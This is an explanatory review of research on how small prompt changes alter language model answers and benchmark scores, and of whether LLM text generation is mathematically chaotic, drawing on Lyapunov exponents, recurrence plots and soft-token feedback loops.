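2. The second run repeats them exactly, and 30 answers differ from the first run.
3. The third run adds a space to each prompt, and 80 answers differ from the first run.

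The raw flip rate is 8%, but 3% is variation that was there anyway, so the space accounts for about 5%.

Unedited control runs have to use the same settings as the edited runs. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models that repeatedly process their own output. At a temperature of 0.8, about 35% of pairs of unedited runs ended up differing, and the paper subtracts this share from the share that differed after an edit. It warns against using the 35% figure at other temperatures.

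Subtracting the control rate from the observed rate works well when the control rate is low. When the control rate is high, it underestimates the edit's effect, because random variation between runs reverses some of the changes the edit causes. With only two possible answers, if reruns differ at rate r and the edit independently flips a share e of answers, the observed rate is e + r − 2er. With r = 0.35 and e = 0.20, the observed rate is 0.41. Subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.06, less than a third of the true effect.

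Researchers who want to know whether a particular piece of information affects a model's answers also need to measure how often rewording alone changes them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the test gives little reason to think that the model was especially sensitive to gender. Both figures include any variation between identical runs, so the 14.1% does not measure sensitivity to wording alone.

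### FormatSpread

The best-known early measurements come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which defines a grammar for prompt formats. A format consists of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separators after them, the spacing between fields, capitalization and any numbering style. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and labels, ignoring capitalization. The instructions and worked examples in the prompt stayed the same across formats.

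The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each. Across Llama 2 and Falcon models and different numbers of worked examples, the median spread was 7.5 points. For Llama-2-13B, the spread reached 76 points. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

In one task, the model had to assign a passage to one of four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels would score 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model systematically towards wrong labels rather than just making its answers noisier.

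In another experiment, Sclar and colleagues recorded Llama-2-7B's final hidden state for prompts in ten formats and trained a simple classifier to recognise the format from it. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks tested. A format therefore shifts the hidden state consistently, which random rounding errors would not do.

The effect on accuracy was much harder to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two successive small changes to a prompt format and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is the rate expected if the three scores were in random order.

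Testing every format on every question takes a lot of computation, so their tool, FormatSpread, first tries each format on a few questions. It then runs most of its tests on the formats that seem best or worst. With 320 formats per task, it found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama-2-70B. These figures are not comparable with the 7.5 points from ten formats. They also don't allow a fair comparison between the two models, because Sclar and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 by its written answers and Llama by the probabilities of the answer options.

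### One added space

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, measured how many answers changed, as well as accuracy. They put 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or judging grammar, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three sizes of Llama 2 at temperature 0. They tried 24 versions of the prompt, with changes such as a different output format, a greeting, an offer of a tip or a "jailbreak" meant to bypass a model's safety rules.

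Adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's answers, or about 5%. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the beginning and to 78.4% with it at the end. A drop of 0.1 points is a net loss of about 11 correct answers, so nearly all the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Asking for a specific output format, such as JSON, changed at least 10% of answers. The spaces had no effect on Llama because its software removed them before the text reached the model.

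The title refers to the butterfly effect of chaos theory. Salinas and Morstatter do not report rerunning the unedited prompt, apparently because they assumed that temperature 0 made the outputs deterministic. Without a rerun, it is unclear how many of the changes the space caused. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed some answers between identical runs in later tests by Atil and colleagues, so the space probably did not cause all 500 changes.

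### Does the scoring exaggerate the effect?

A change in prompt format can lower a model's benchmark score without making its answers worse, because benchmarks often use rigid scoring rules. One method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model gives to the option labels, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as its answer. If the model would have begun its answer with "The answer is", all four labels may be improbable, and their ranking may reveal little about the answer it would have given. Another method searches the written answer for a fixed pattern and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

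Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how the scoring method affects prompt sensitivity, using seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates. They compared the usual scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the second model judged the answers. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

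On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made little difference. This supports the view that the problem is rigid scoring, not automatic scoring in general. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 answers by four models, that accuracy differences between formats depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer. Sclar and colleagues had found that a single formatting change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they scored answers by matching the beginning of the written text, but in 11% when they scored by ranking the options by probability.

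The objection explains much of the spread in accuracy, but some sensitivity remains. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. With twelve templates, however, each would need to depart from the usual result on only about 2.6% of questions, independently of the others, to produce that 27%.

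### Larger models and reasoning models

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive. In the tests by Salinas and Morstatter, larger Llama 2 models generally changed fewer answers. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the standard deviation of Llama 2's scores across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), another 2024 study found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5, but was still affected by it.

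*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma or a line break, shifted scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by up to 23% in either direction. The problem appeared in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and larger models were no less sensitive. Telling the model which separator the prompt used made it more robust.

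Reasoning models seem less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three very different prompts. One asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert and follow a given method, and one allowed only a single letter as the answer. No model's accuracy varied by more than 1.5 points. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect either. *ReasonIF* (2025) also found little change when it reworded the instructions for three reasoning models.

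High scores explain part of this stability. GPT-5 got 98.8% of Ku's questions right with one prompt and 98.6% with another, so at most 2.6% of its answers could have changed between right and wrong. The two smallest models scored only 57% to 63%, so many more of their answers could have changed, but their average scores were also stable. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of these models scored from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt, but this did not recur on the larger set.

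A model's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points in Ku's test, but it changed 14.1% of its medical answers after a paraphrase in the test by Yang and colleagues. The two tests used different questions, and the 14.1% includes changes that would occur between runs even without a paraphrase. None of these studies compares the same model before and after reasoning training, so they cannot show that the training reduced sensitivity.

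*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control for three models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models had to call software functions with the right arguments in 150 tasks at temperature 0. Each model ran the original prompts ten times and each of four harmlessly edited versions five times. The edits removed extra whitespace, put labels around the request, or added a general instruction before or after it.

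For pass-or-fail results, the square of the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is almost exactly the share of tasks on which they disagree. The published standard deviations therefore give these rates:

| Model | Two identical runs disagree | Two edited versions disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |
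| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.3 points |

Chen and colleagues report a much larger gap between edits and reruns, but they compare differences on single tasks after edits with differences in whole-run scores between reruns. Whole-run scores are averages over 150 tasks, so they differ much less. On the same scale, the edits had a modest effect on two models and no measurable effect on the third. These rates are based on small counts. Across the ten identical runs, the result changed at least once on only one task for the smaller Llama, three for the larger one and four for Gemini.

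## Whether ordinary text generation is chaotic

One changed word can redirect the rest of an answer, which resembles the butterfly effect of chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small differences also grow exponentially. Researchers have shown that tiny differences can redirect a text, but they have not yet shown that these differences grow exponentially.

### A simple chaotic map

If you start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x), the values stay between 0 and 1, and from almost every starting point they never settle into a cycle. For example, starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022.

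To see how an error grows, write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4·sin²θ·cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent expresses the same growth as an average over a long run:

λ = lim (1/n)·Σ ln|f′(xᵢ)|, as n goes to infinity.

Here f′(x) = 4 − 8x, and the average is ln 2, or about 0.69, for almost every starting point. The error doubles per step on average, although a step near x = 0.5, where the slope is close to zero, can shrink it. An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of an FP64 rounding error, reaches order 1 after about 53 steps, because 2⁵³ × 10⁻¹⁶ is about 0.9. Farid gives the general rule that an error of size δ takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. Reducing the initial error to 10⁻³² therefore only extends the forecast from 53 steps to 106.

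Neither exponential separation nor staying bounded without repeating is enough for chaos on its own. The rule x → 2x doubles every error at each step, but its values grow without bound. A clock hand that moves by an irrational fraction of a turn at each step never returns to exactly the same position, but two hands moving by the same fraction stay the same distance apart.

### The argument for text

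The case for chaos in text generation rests on four premises:

1. A fixed rule determines each state from the one before.
2. The states stay within a bounded region.
3. Nearby states separate exponentially on average.
4. The states never settle into a cycle.

Text generation is deterministic under greedy decoding if the arithmetic is repeatable. With random sampling, generation is a random process, so a test for chaos would have to use the same random numbers in the two runs it compares.

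The second premise, that the hidden state stays bounded, holds almost automatically because normalization keeps the final hidden state at a roughly constant length, whatever the model writes. This is true even of a model that repeats one word forever, so boundedness does little to show that text generation is chaotic.

The other two premises depend on what counts as the state. The hidden state of the newest token, though a natural choice, does not determine what comes next, because attention also uses the keys and values of earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues therefore conclude that the state is spread over the whole context. They compare generation to systems with a delay, whose next step depends on a stretch of their past.

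### Following slightly different prompts

To test the third premise, Jaca and colleagues added small random perturbations, of length 0.00035 or 0.0004, to the embeddings of a prompt and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue each version with greedy decoding. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They mainly measured the separation between two runs by the cosine distance between their final hidden states over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

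In about 90% of the pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank, which made the estimated exponent negative. When one run eventually chose a different token, the distance jumped and soon stopped growing. An exponential curve generally fitted these measurements poorly.

Fitting an exponential curve to a distance that doesn't grow exponentially can produce a positive exponent that means little. Suppose the distance stays at 0.001 for 100 tokens and then jumps to 0.5. An exponential curve through the start and the end has a growth rate of ln(500)/100, or 0.062 per token. If the jump comes after 200 tokens, the rate is 0.031. Because the distance didn't grow before the jump, the fitted rate only reflects how long the jump took to arrive.

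Jaca and colleagues recognise that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. They propose using the first-divergence time instead, which is the number of tokens before the outputs of two runs differ, and treat a short time as a sign of stronger chaos. They also argue that jumps are normal in chaotic systems with discrete states, where trajectories can stay close for a while and then separate quickly when they reach a more unstable region.

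The distance rose more gradually when it was measured between the meanings of whole sentences, using a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector. The paper attributes this to averaging, since a sentence vector combines many tokens. The smoother curve is therefore weak evidence that the distance grows smoothly in the model itself.

### What limiting attention reveals

In another test, Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens. The runs never diverged with w = 1, because no information could pass between positions. They diverged almost at once with other very small windows, never with medium windows, and after a delay with large ones.

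The medium windows are the most informative. The runs begin with the same tokens, and the perturbed prompt eventually falls outside the window. In a model with 28 layers and a window of w = 10, each layer can carry information forward by at most 9 positions, so the prompt can influence at most the next 252. If both runs have chosen the same tokens up to that point, their calculations become identical, whereas a small difference in a chaotic system would have kept growing.

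Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth, but the test does not show that the perturbation grows as the text gets longer. Attention does carry the perturbation, since a transformer has no other way to pass information between positions. With a large window, each new token attends to the perturbed prompt again, so the same small disturbance can act at every step until two candidate tokens score almost equally and it can change which one is chosen.

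Perturbing a prompt that stays in the context is therefore more like changing a parameter than changing a starting point. In the map 4x(1 − x), it would be like replacing the 4 with 3.9999 for the whole run rather than changing the initial x once. A system can be sensitive to a parameter without being chaotic. For example, two clocks that run at slightly different speeds drift apart, but the gap grows in proportion to time, not exponentially.

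The state can formally be defined as the whole context, which includes the prompt. A perturbation in the prompt then stays the same size forever and contributes an exponent of zero. For chaos, some other part of the state would have to diverge exponentially between the two runs, and the measurements show no such divergence before the first changed token.

### Text does not respond to the smallest changes

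A Lyapunov exponent describes how infinitesimal differences grow, but such differences in the prompt's embeddings do not change text generated by greedy decoding. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and the top token leads by some margin at every step. A small enough change to the embeddings moves every logit by less than half the smallest margin, so all 1,000 tokens stay the same. The text is therefore a piecewise constant function of the embeddings, changing only at the boundaries between regions.

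Jones reaches the same conclusion from a loop that feeds a weighted average of token embeddings back to the model. As the temperature approaches zero, this loop turns into greedy decoding and its derivative vanishes, except near ties. Jones explicitly does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic.

The definition of an exponent for text in Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, runs into this problem. It compares the embedded text after m steps with the text from a perturbed prompt, and lets the perturbation δ₀ shrink to zero:

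λ_m = lim (1/m)·ln( |δ_m| / |δ₀| ).

For small enough δ₀, both runs generate the same tokens. The exponent is then zero if the embedded text includes the prompt, because δ_m equals δ₀, and minus infinity if it includes only the generated tokens, because δ_m is zero. This definition can therefore give a positive value only at an exact tie.

The size of the flat regions also matters. If they shrank exponentially as the text got longer, text generation would still behave much like a chaotic system in practice. Following the map 4x(1 − x) for 1,000 steps requires knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal places. Text requires far less precision, judging by the density of small margins that Du and colleagues found in TinyLlama (about 0.16 of all steps per unit of margin). At that density, the smallest margin among n steps is typically about 1/(0.16·n), which is 0.006 for 1,000 tokens and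 0.0006 for 10,000. As long as the disturbance does not grow, it only has to be ten times smaller to leave a text ten times as long unchanged.

Shrinking the initial difference could distinguish the two explanations. If differences grow exponentially at rate λ, making the initial difference eight times smaller delays the first changed token by a fixed number of steps, ln(8)/λ. If the difference stays constant and changes a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, the same reduction makes the first change take eight times as long to appear.

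Yuan and colleagues' experiments with number formats provide a rough test of whether rounding errors grow exponentially during text generation. On MATH500, answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first diverged at token 65 on average in BF16 and at token 395 in FP16, whose rounding is eight times finer. Exponential growth at a rate of 0.0063 per token could explain this 330-token delay. At that rate, answers in FP32, whose rounding is another 8,192 times finer, should diverge around token 1,800. About 94% of the FP32 answers never diverged, although this model's answers typically run to thousands of tokens. The few that did diverged at token 1,826 on average, close to the prediction, but exponential growth at a common rate should have changed most of the answers.

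The test is indirect because rounding adds new errors at every step instead of one at the start, and growth rates could differ between problems. Still, the waiting explanation more easily accounts for the many answers that never changed.

### Perturbations close to the rounding error

A direct test would measure the first-divergence time over a wide range of perturbation sizes, but FP16 allows only a narrow range. Jaca and colleagues say that a perturbation must be larger than the noise floor of the arithmetic, about 0.0005 in the activations, but too small to change the first token. Their perturbation sizes of 0.00035 and 0.0004 are the total length of a change to the whole prompt, so they can't be compared directly with that floor.

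A prompt of 50 tokens has 76,800 embedding entries in this model, so a random perturbation of length 0.0004 changes a typical entry by only 0.0000014. If the entry is about 0.01, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.0000076 apart, and rounding would usually erase the change. Only changes to smaller entries, and a few that cross a rounding boundary, would survive. The test of attention windows used an even smaller perturbation of 0.0001.

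Jaca and colleagues reply that differences inside the layers were still proportional to the initial perturbation in the range they used. They regard that perturbation as the closest the hardware allows to an infinitesimal change. This is a reasonable defence of the finding that tiny differences can change a text, since it does not matter to a reader whether the experimenter or the rounding caused the change. The defence does not help much with measuring a growth rate, which requires a range of sizes between the rounding error and the point where differences stop growing. Repeating the experiment in FP32 would extend that range by about four powers of ten, and FP64 by more than twelve.

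### Recurrence plots and fractal dimension

Jaca and colleagues also looked for chaos within a single run using a recurrence plot, which marks every pair of times at which a system is in nearly the same state. A periodic system produces long diagonal lines, because two stretches that match once keep matching. A chaotic system produces shorter diagonals, because similar stretches eventually separate, while pure noise produces mostly isolated points.

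The hidden states after the first layer looked like noise. After the last layer, the plots contained many short diagonals of different lengths, and blocks where the model stayed on one subject. Stripes appeared when it wrote lists or repeated a template.

Short diagonals can also appear in a random process. Farid made recurrence plots of GPT-2 with random sampling and measured the share of marked points that lay on diagonal lines. The median share was 0.67 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. Diagonals were therefore still common at 0.9, even though the words were sampled randomly. Any text that reuses phrases or returns to a subject should produce some diagonals.

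The correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of close pairs of points grows with the distance allowed between them. If C(ε) is the share of pairs closer than ε, the dimension D₂ is the exponent in C(ε) ∝ ε^D₂. Doubling ε doubles the number of close pairs when the points are spread along a line, so D₂ is 1, and quadruples it when they are spread over a surface, so D₂ is 2. Many chaotic systems have a dimension that is not a whole number.

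First-layer states behaved like random vectors in 1,536 dimensions, apart from repeated tokens, while last-layer states appeared to lie on a structure with far fewer dimensions. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this last-layer pattern. The estimated dimension depended on the choice of distance, so Jaca and colleagues treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value.

A low dimension alone is weak evidence of chaos. The paper's appendix reports that the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings also had a much lower dimension than random vectors, even though the table is a fixed list with no dynamics. Learned representations of language are structured whether or not the process that produces them is chaotic.

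The paper claims in its abstract to demonstrate hallmark signatures of chaos, but in its discussion it claims only evidence for the possibility of such behaviour. Its experiments on generated text used only one model.

### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents across layers

Li and colleagues go further and state that their experiments confirm that language models are chaotic systems. Their main tool is a quasi-Lyapunov exponent that treats layers as time. If a perturbation δ_m at layer m becomes δ_n at layer n, the exponent is

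λ = lim 1/(n − m) · ln( |δ_n| / |δ_m| ), as δ_m goes to zero.

They acknowledge that this differs from the classical exponent, because a model has a fixed number of layers and each layer applies a different function. The classical exponent is defined for a single rule applied indefinitely.

The experiment used a Qwen model with 40 layers and the input "Cats are animals". Li and colleagues altered one entry of one token's hidden state, either by 0.01 or by 1%, and compared every entry of the next layer's output with the original. They labelled an output entry divergent if it changed by more than the entry they had altered, and convergent otherwise. Entries were mostly convergent in shallow layers and much more often divergent in deep ones.

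Judging each entry separately can hide growth. If the change spreads evenly over all 5,120 entries and moves each by a tenth of the original amount, every entry counts as convergent, but the difference between the two hidden states is about seven times as long as before (0.1 × √5,120). A positive exponent also doesn't necessarily mean that a perturbation grew relative to the hidden state, which itself became about 8% longer per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A perturbation that grew at the same rate would have an exponent of 0.075.

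In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the 5% of activations closest to zero to zero at every layer. Accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but the experiment altered the calculation at every layer, not just its starting point. Repeated interference also degrades many systems that are not chaotic. In addition, the fall in accuracy does not measure how fast a small difference grows.

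### Finite times and finite differences

Farid's reply to the problem of few layers is to measure exponents over a finite number of steps K:

Λ_K = (1/K)·ln σ_max( J_K ⋯ J₂·J₁ ).

The J's are the Jacobians of the successive steps, and σ_max is the largest singular value of their product. The exponent is well defined for six layers or a hundred, but a positive value shows only that a small perturbation in some direction grew over those K steps. This can happen even in a system that is stable in the long run.

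Jones found a repeating cycle of eight steps in the loop that feeds back average embeddings. Each step stretched some direction, by factors from 1.2 to 21, but every direction shrank over the full cycle because the steps stretched different directions, much as the layers of the Pythia models do.

Another objection is that ordinary exponents ignore differences of finite size, and for text only finite differences matter. Physicists who study turbulence faced a similar problem. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent for errors that are not infinitesimal. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* defines it through the time T_r(δ) that an error of size δ needs to grow by a factor r:

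λ(δ) = ln r / ⟨T_r(δ)⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over many runs. For the map 4x(1 − x), small errors double in about one step whatever their size, so λ(δ) stays near 0.69 as δ shrinks. If text diverges only when a constant disturbance meets a near-tie, T_r is proportional to 1/δ and λ(δ) falls towards zero with δ. Plotting this exponent would put the first-divergence time of Jaca and colleagues to good use.

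The result could depend on how one measures distance. According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), the finite-size exponent may depend on the norm, unlike the ordinary exponent. In the text experiments, some distance measures rose gradually while others jumped at the first token that differed.

Irregular behaviour can occur even when the Lyapunov exponent is negative, as Politi and Torcini (2009) describe in *Stable chaos*. They study long rows of simple maps, where each map is influenced by its neighbours and follows a rule with a sudden jump. Infinitesimal differences shrink, but a finite difference can cross the jump and spread along the row. The system eventually settles into a cycle, but the average time this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the row. With 100 maps, the cycle is already practically unreachable.

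This is the strongest analogy for text, where tiny differences also have no effect until they change a token, which then affects everything that follows. It shows that the flat regions do not rule out a broader kind of irregular behaviour. For text to pass the corresponding test, researchers would still have to fix the size of the context window and show that the time before greedy output repeats grows exponentially with that size. Neither Jaca and colleagues nor Li and colleagues attempt this.

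### Does the text repeat?

If a model can see only a fixed number of recent tokens, its greedy output must eventually repeat, because there are finitely many possible windows. This is a weaker objection to calling text generation chaotic than it may seem, because the number of windows can be enormous. Jaca and colleagues' experiments used a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, which allow about 10^16,042 windows. The map 4x(1 − x) must also repeat when a computer runs it, since FP64 contains finitely many numbers, and people still reasonably call it chaotic.

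How soon repetition starts matters, and in small models it often starts quickly. Farid sampled 120 texts of 200 tokens from GPT-2 at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% ended in a repeating loop, compared with 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. For Pythia-160M, the figures at 0.3 and 0.5 were 74% and 48%. In greedy decoding, such a loop is a periodic orbit and therefore not chaotic.

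Newer models may behave differently. Farid found no exact loops when Qwen3-0.6B reasoned about 18 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2, but on 13 of them it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached its 1,024-token limit. Because this test used random sampling, it cannot show whether the irregularity was chaotic.

A context that keeps growing creates the opposite problem, because it is longer at each step and so no state ever returns. Even a model that writes "yes" forever satisfies the fourth premise trivially. Farid therefore treats loops as repetition in the recent tokens, not in the full state. The rest of the state does change during a loop. In GPT-2, the smallest lead of the repeated tokens over their competitors rose from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth, so the loop became harder to leave.

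Answers also usually end after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, whereas a Lyapunov exponent is an average over an endless run. A finite-time exponent would be a sensible substitute. Farid says that researchers have measured how nearby texts diverge, but that nobody has measured this exponent for a language model.

### Does numerical noise make models indeterministic?

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues make the philosophical argument that chaotic networks amplify the rounding noise of parallel hardware until it changes the output, so nobody can repeat a run exactly.

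Some researchers argue that a program that anyone can restart from the same state has nothing at stake, so nothing can have meaning for it. In answer to this criticism, Karelin and colleagues suggest that an unrepeatable run is "mortal" and therefore more like the activity of a living thing. They add that the system must also benefit from its unpredictability.

Chaos is deterministic, so it cannot be the source of indeterminism. It can only amplify variation that comes from elsewhere, and in a language model that variation comes mainly from the batch. An operator who recorded every batch on a server with repeatable kernels could replay an answer exactly, even if the customer could not have predicted it.

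Karelin and colleagues accept that the variation can be traced to its source, but suggest that complete determinism may be impractical for the most advanced models. That suggestion is less convincing in late 2026, now that DeepSeek-V4's kernels and the method of Xin and colleagues remove the effect of the batch with only a modest loss of speed.

The evidence for chaotic amplification is also indirect. Karelin and colleagues cite *Transient Chaos in BERT* (Inoue, Ohara and colleagues, 2021) as an explicit demonstration in transformers. That study used ALBERT, which normally applies the same layer 12 or 24 times to represent a sentence. Inoue and colleagues applied the layer hundreds of times and found chaotic behaviour that lasted longer in the trained network than in a random one, but eventually died out. In every case they examined, the vectors for all the tokens in the sentence ended up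 identical. ALBERT did not generate text in this experiment, and most language models do not reuse a single layer. The argument holds without chaos, since a near-tie between candidate words is enough for a rounding difference to change which one is chosen.

Karelin and colleagues propose a demanding test. A system fails if someone can remove its randomness without affecting its behaviour, because the randomness then plays no constructive role. The available measurements suggest that ordinary text generation fails this test. When Yuan and colleagues removed most of the numerical noise by switching to FP32, the competition mathematics score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became stable without getting noticeably worse.

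Random sampling, by contrast, can improve results. The programming model DeepSWE-preview solved many more problems at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. But developers add that randomness on purpose, and a program can reproduce it from a seed. If the seed came from a physical noise source and nobody recorded it, the run would be unrepeatable even without rounding or chaos. Supporting the claim about numerical noise would require a model that performs worse without the noise and does not recover when ordinary sampling adds the same amount of variation.

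## Feedback loops in which chaos can be computed

Greedy decoding discards small differences at every step because it feeds only the most probable token back into the model. Some newer methods feed back the probabilities instead, so a difference in the tenth decimal place can survive into the next step, and researchers can calculate whether it grows.

Soft Thinking, a reasoning method from 2025, feeds the model a soft token, which is an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "blue". Soft tokens are meant to let the model follow several lines of thought at once, but trained models often don't preserve the mixture. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, blended three words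 such as "blood", "grass" and "sky" in proportions of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and asked models for the colour. On average, the models gave 99.5% of the probability to red.

### A language model as a repeated map

In October 2026, Jones simplified this kind of feedback until the theory of chaos applied to it. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one soft token x. It computes the logits z(x), and the program converts them into probabilities and averages the embeddings:

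F(x) = Eᵀ · softmax( z(x)/T ).

E is the table of token embeddings and T is the temperature. The result replaces x instead of being appended to the text, so the context never grows. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Jones studied in most detail, the whole state is a vector of 896 numbers.

This removes the main obstacles to defining chaos for ordinary text. Each state depends only on the one before. The states stay bounded, because an average of embeddings can't leave the region that the embeddings span. The map is also smooth, so infinitesimal differences have a well-defined growth rate. The published version of Soft Thinking keeps only the most probable tokens, which would introduce jumps, so Jones uses all of them. The remaining step is to measure whether nearby states separate and whether the loop settles into a cycle.

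Jones varies two settings, the temperature and a steering vector. The main steering vector is the average hidden state for eight philosophical sentences minus the average for eight neutral ones. The program adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at a middle layer, at every position and step. A strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical hidden state. The philosophical content matters little, since random vectors of the same length produced at least as much chaos. The study covers fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 models.

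### Why near-ties magnify differences

Suppose x changes by a small δx. The network's Jacobian J turns this into a change in the final hidden state, δh = J·δx. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the output matrix is the same table E, so the logits change by δz = E·δh. The derivative of softmax then gives the change in the probabilities,

δp = (1/T)·( diag(p) − p·pᵀ )·δz,

and averaging the embeddings with the new probabilities changes the next soft token by Eᵀ·δp. Substituting each step into the next gives the derivative of the loop:

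DF = (1/T)·Σ_p·J, where Σ_p = Eᵀ·( diag(p) − p·pᵀ )·E.

Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread over several tokens with different embeddings, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. If the output matrix differs from E, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance is between input and output embeddings.

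With only two tokens, a and b, the covariance is p(1 − p) times a matrix that depends only on the difference between their embeddings. The temperature and the logits then affect the readout only through p(1 − p)/T.

| Logit gap between the two tokens | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.0005 |

Lowering the temperature makes the loop more sensitive near a tie and much less sensitive elsewhere. At a logit gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the leading token has 99.995% of the probability, so a small change in the logits hardly moves the average. At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T shrinks every difference. Jones proves that the loop then has a single resting state, but the proof applies only at temperatures in the thousands. In four long runs without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures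 between about 0.6 and 1.9.

Magnification near a tie does not necessarily lead to chaos, as a simpler loop by Backour shows. Let u be the share of token A minus the share of token B. If the model carries the mixture through perfectly and has no overall preference for either token, the next value is

u_next = tanh( L·u/2 ).

L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. Near the balanced mixture, u = 0, each step multiplies u by L/2, so that mixture is unstable when L is above 2. With L = 4, a mixture of 51% and 49% moves steadily to about 98% and 2% and stays there. With L = 1, every mixture drifts to 50% and 50%. For any fixed positive L, the mixture settles at a constant value, even if small differences grow at first.

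Chaos requires both the transformer and the readout. If the network passed its input straight through and used the same table for input and output, every step would lower a quantity that can't fall forever, so the loop could neither cycle nor become chaotic. But steering acts mainly through the readout, by making more tokens compete. At the same temperature, the readout in chaotic runs magnified relative differences about 13 times as much per step as in nearly unsteered runs, while the network's contribution barely differed.

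### How common the chaos is

To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the program starts a second copy of the loop 10⁻⁶ away from the first, measures the separation after one step, moves the copy back to the original distance and repeats. It normally discards the first 300 steps and averages the growth over the next 300. Jones labels a setting chaotic if the exponent is above 0.001 per step and the state has no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps.

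A loop that looks chaotic over 600 steps may still settle later. When Jones extended the runs for two random samples of 192 chaotic settings to 100,000 steps, 16 in one sample and 49 in the other ended in cycles, some only after tens of thousands of steps. All but one of the rest kept a positive exponent. "Chaotic" here therefore means chaotic for as long as the loop was run, which is the usual standard in numerical work.

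Rounding noise could also be mistaken for growth, as it was in the measurements by Islam and colleagues. Jones checked 448 settings using exact derivatives, and the two sets of exponents agreed to within 0.0041. Typical exponents in chaotic settings were around 0.3, so noise can't explain them.

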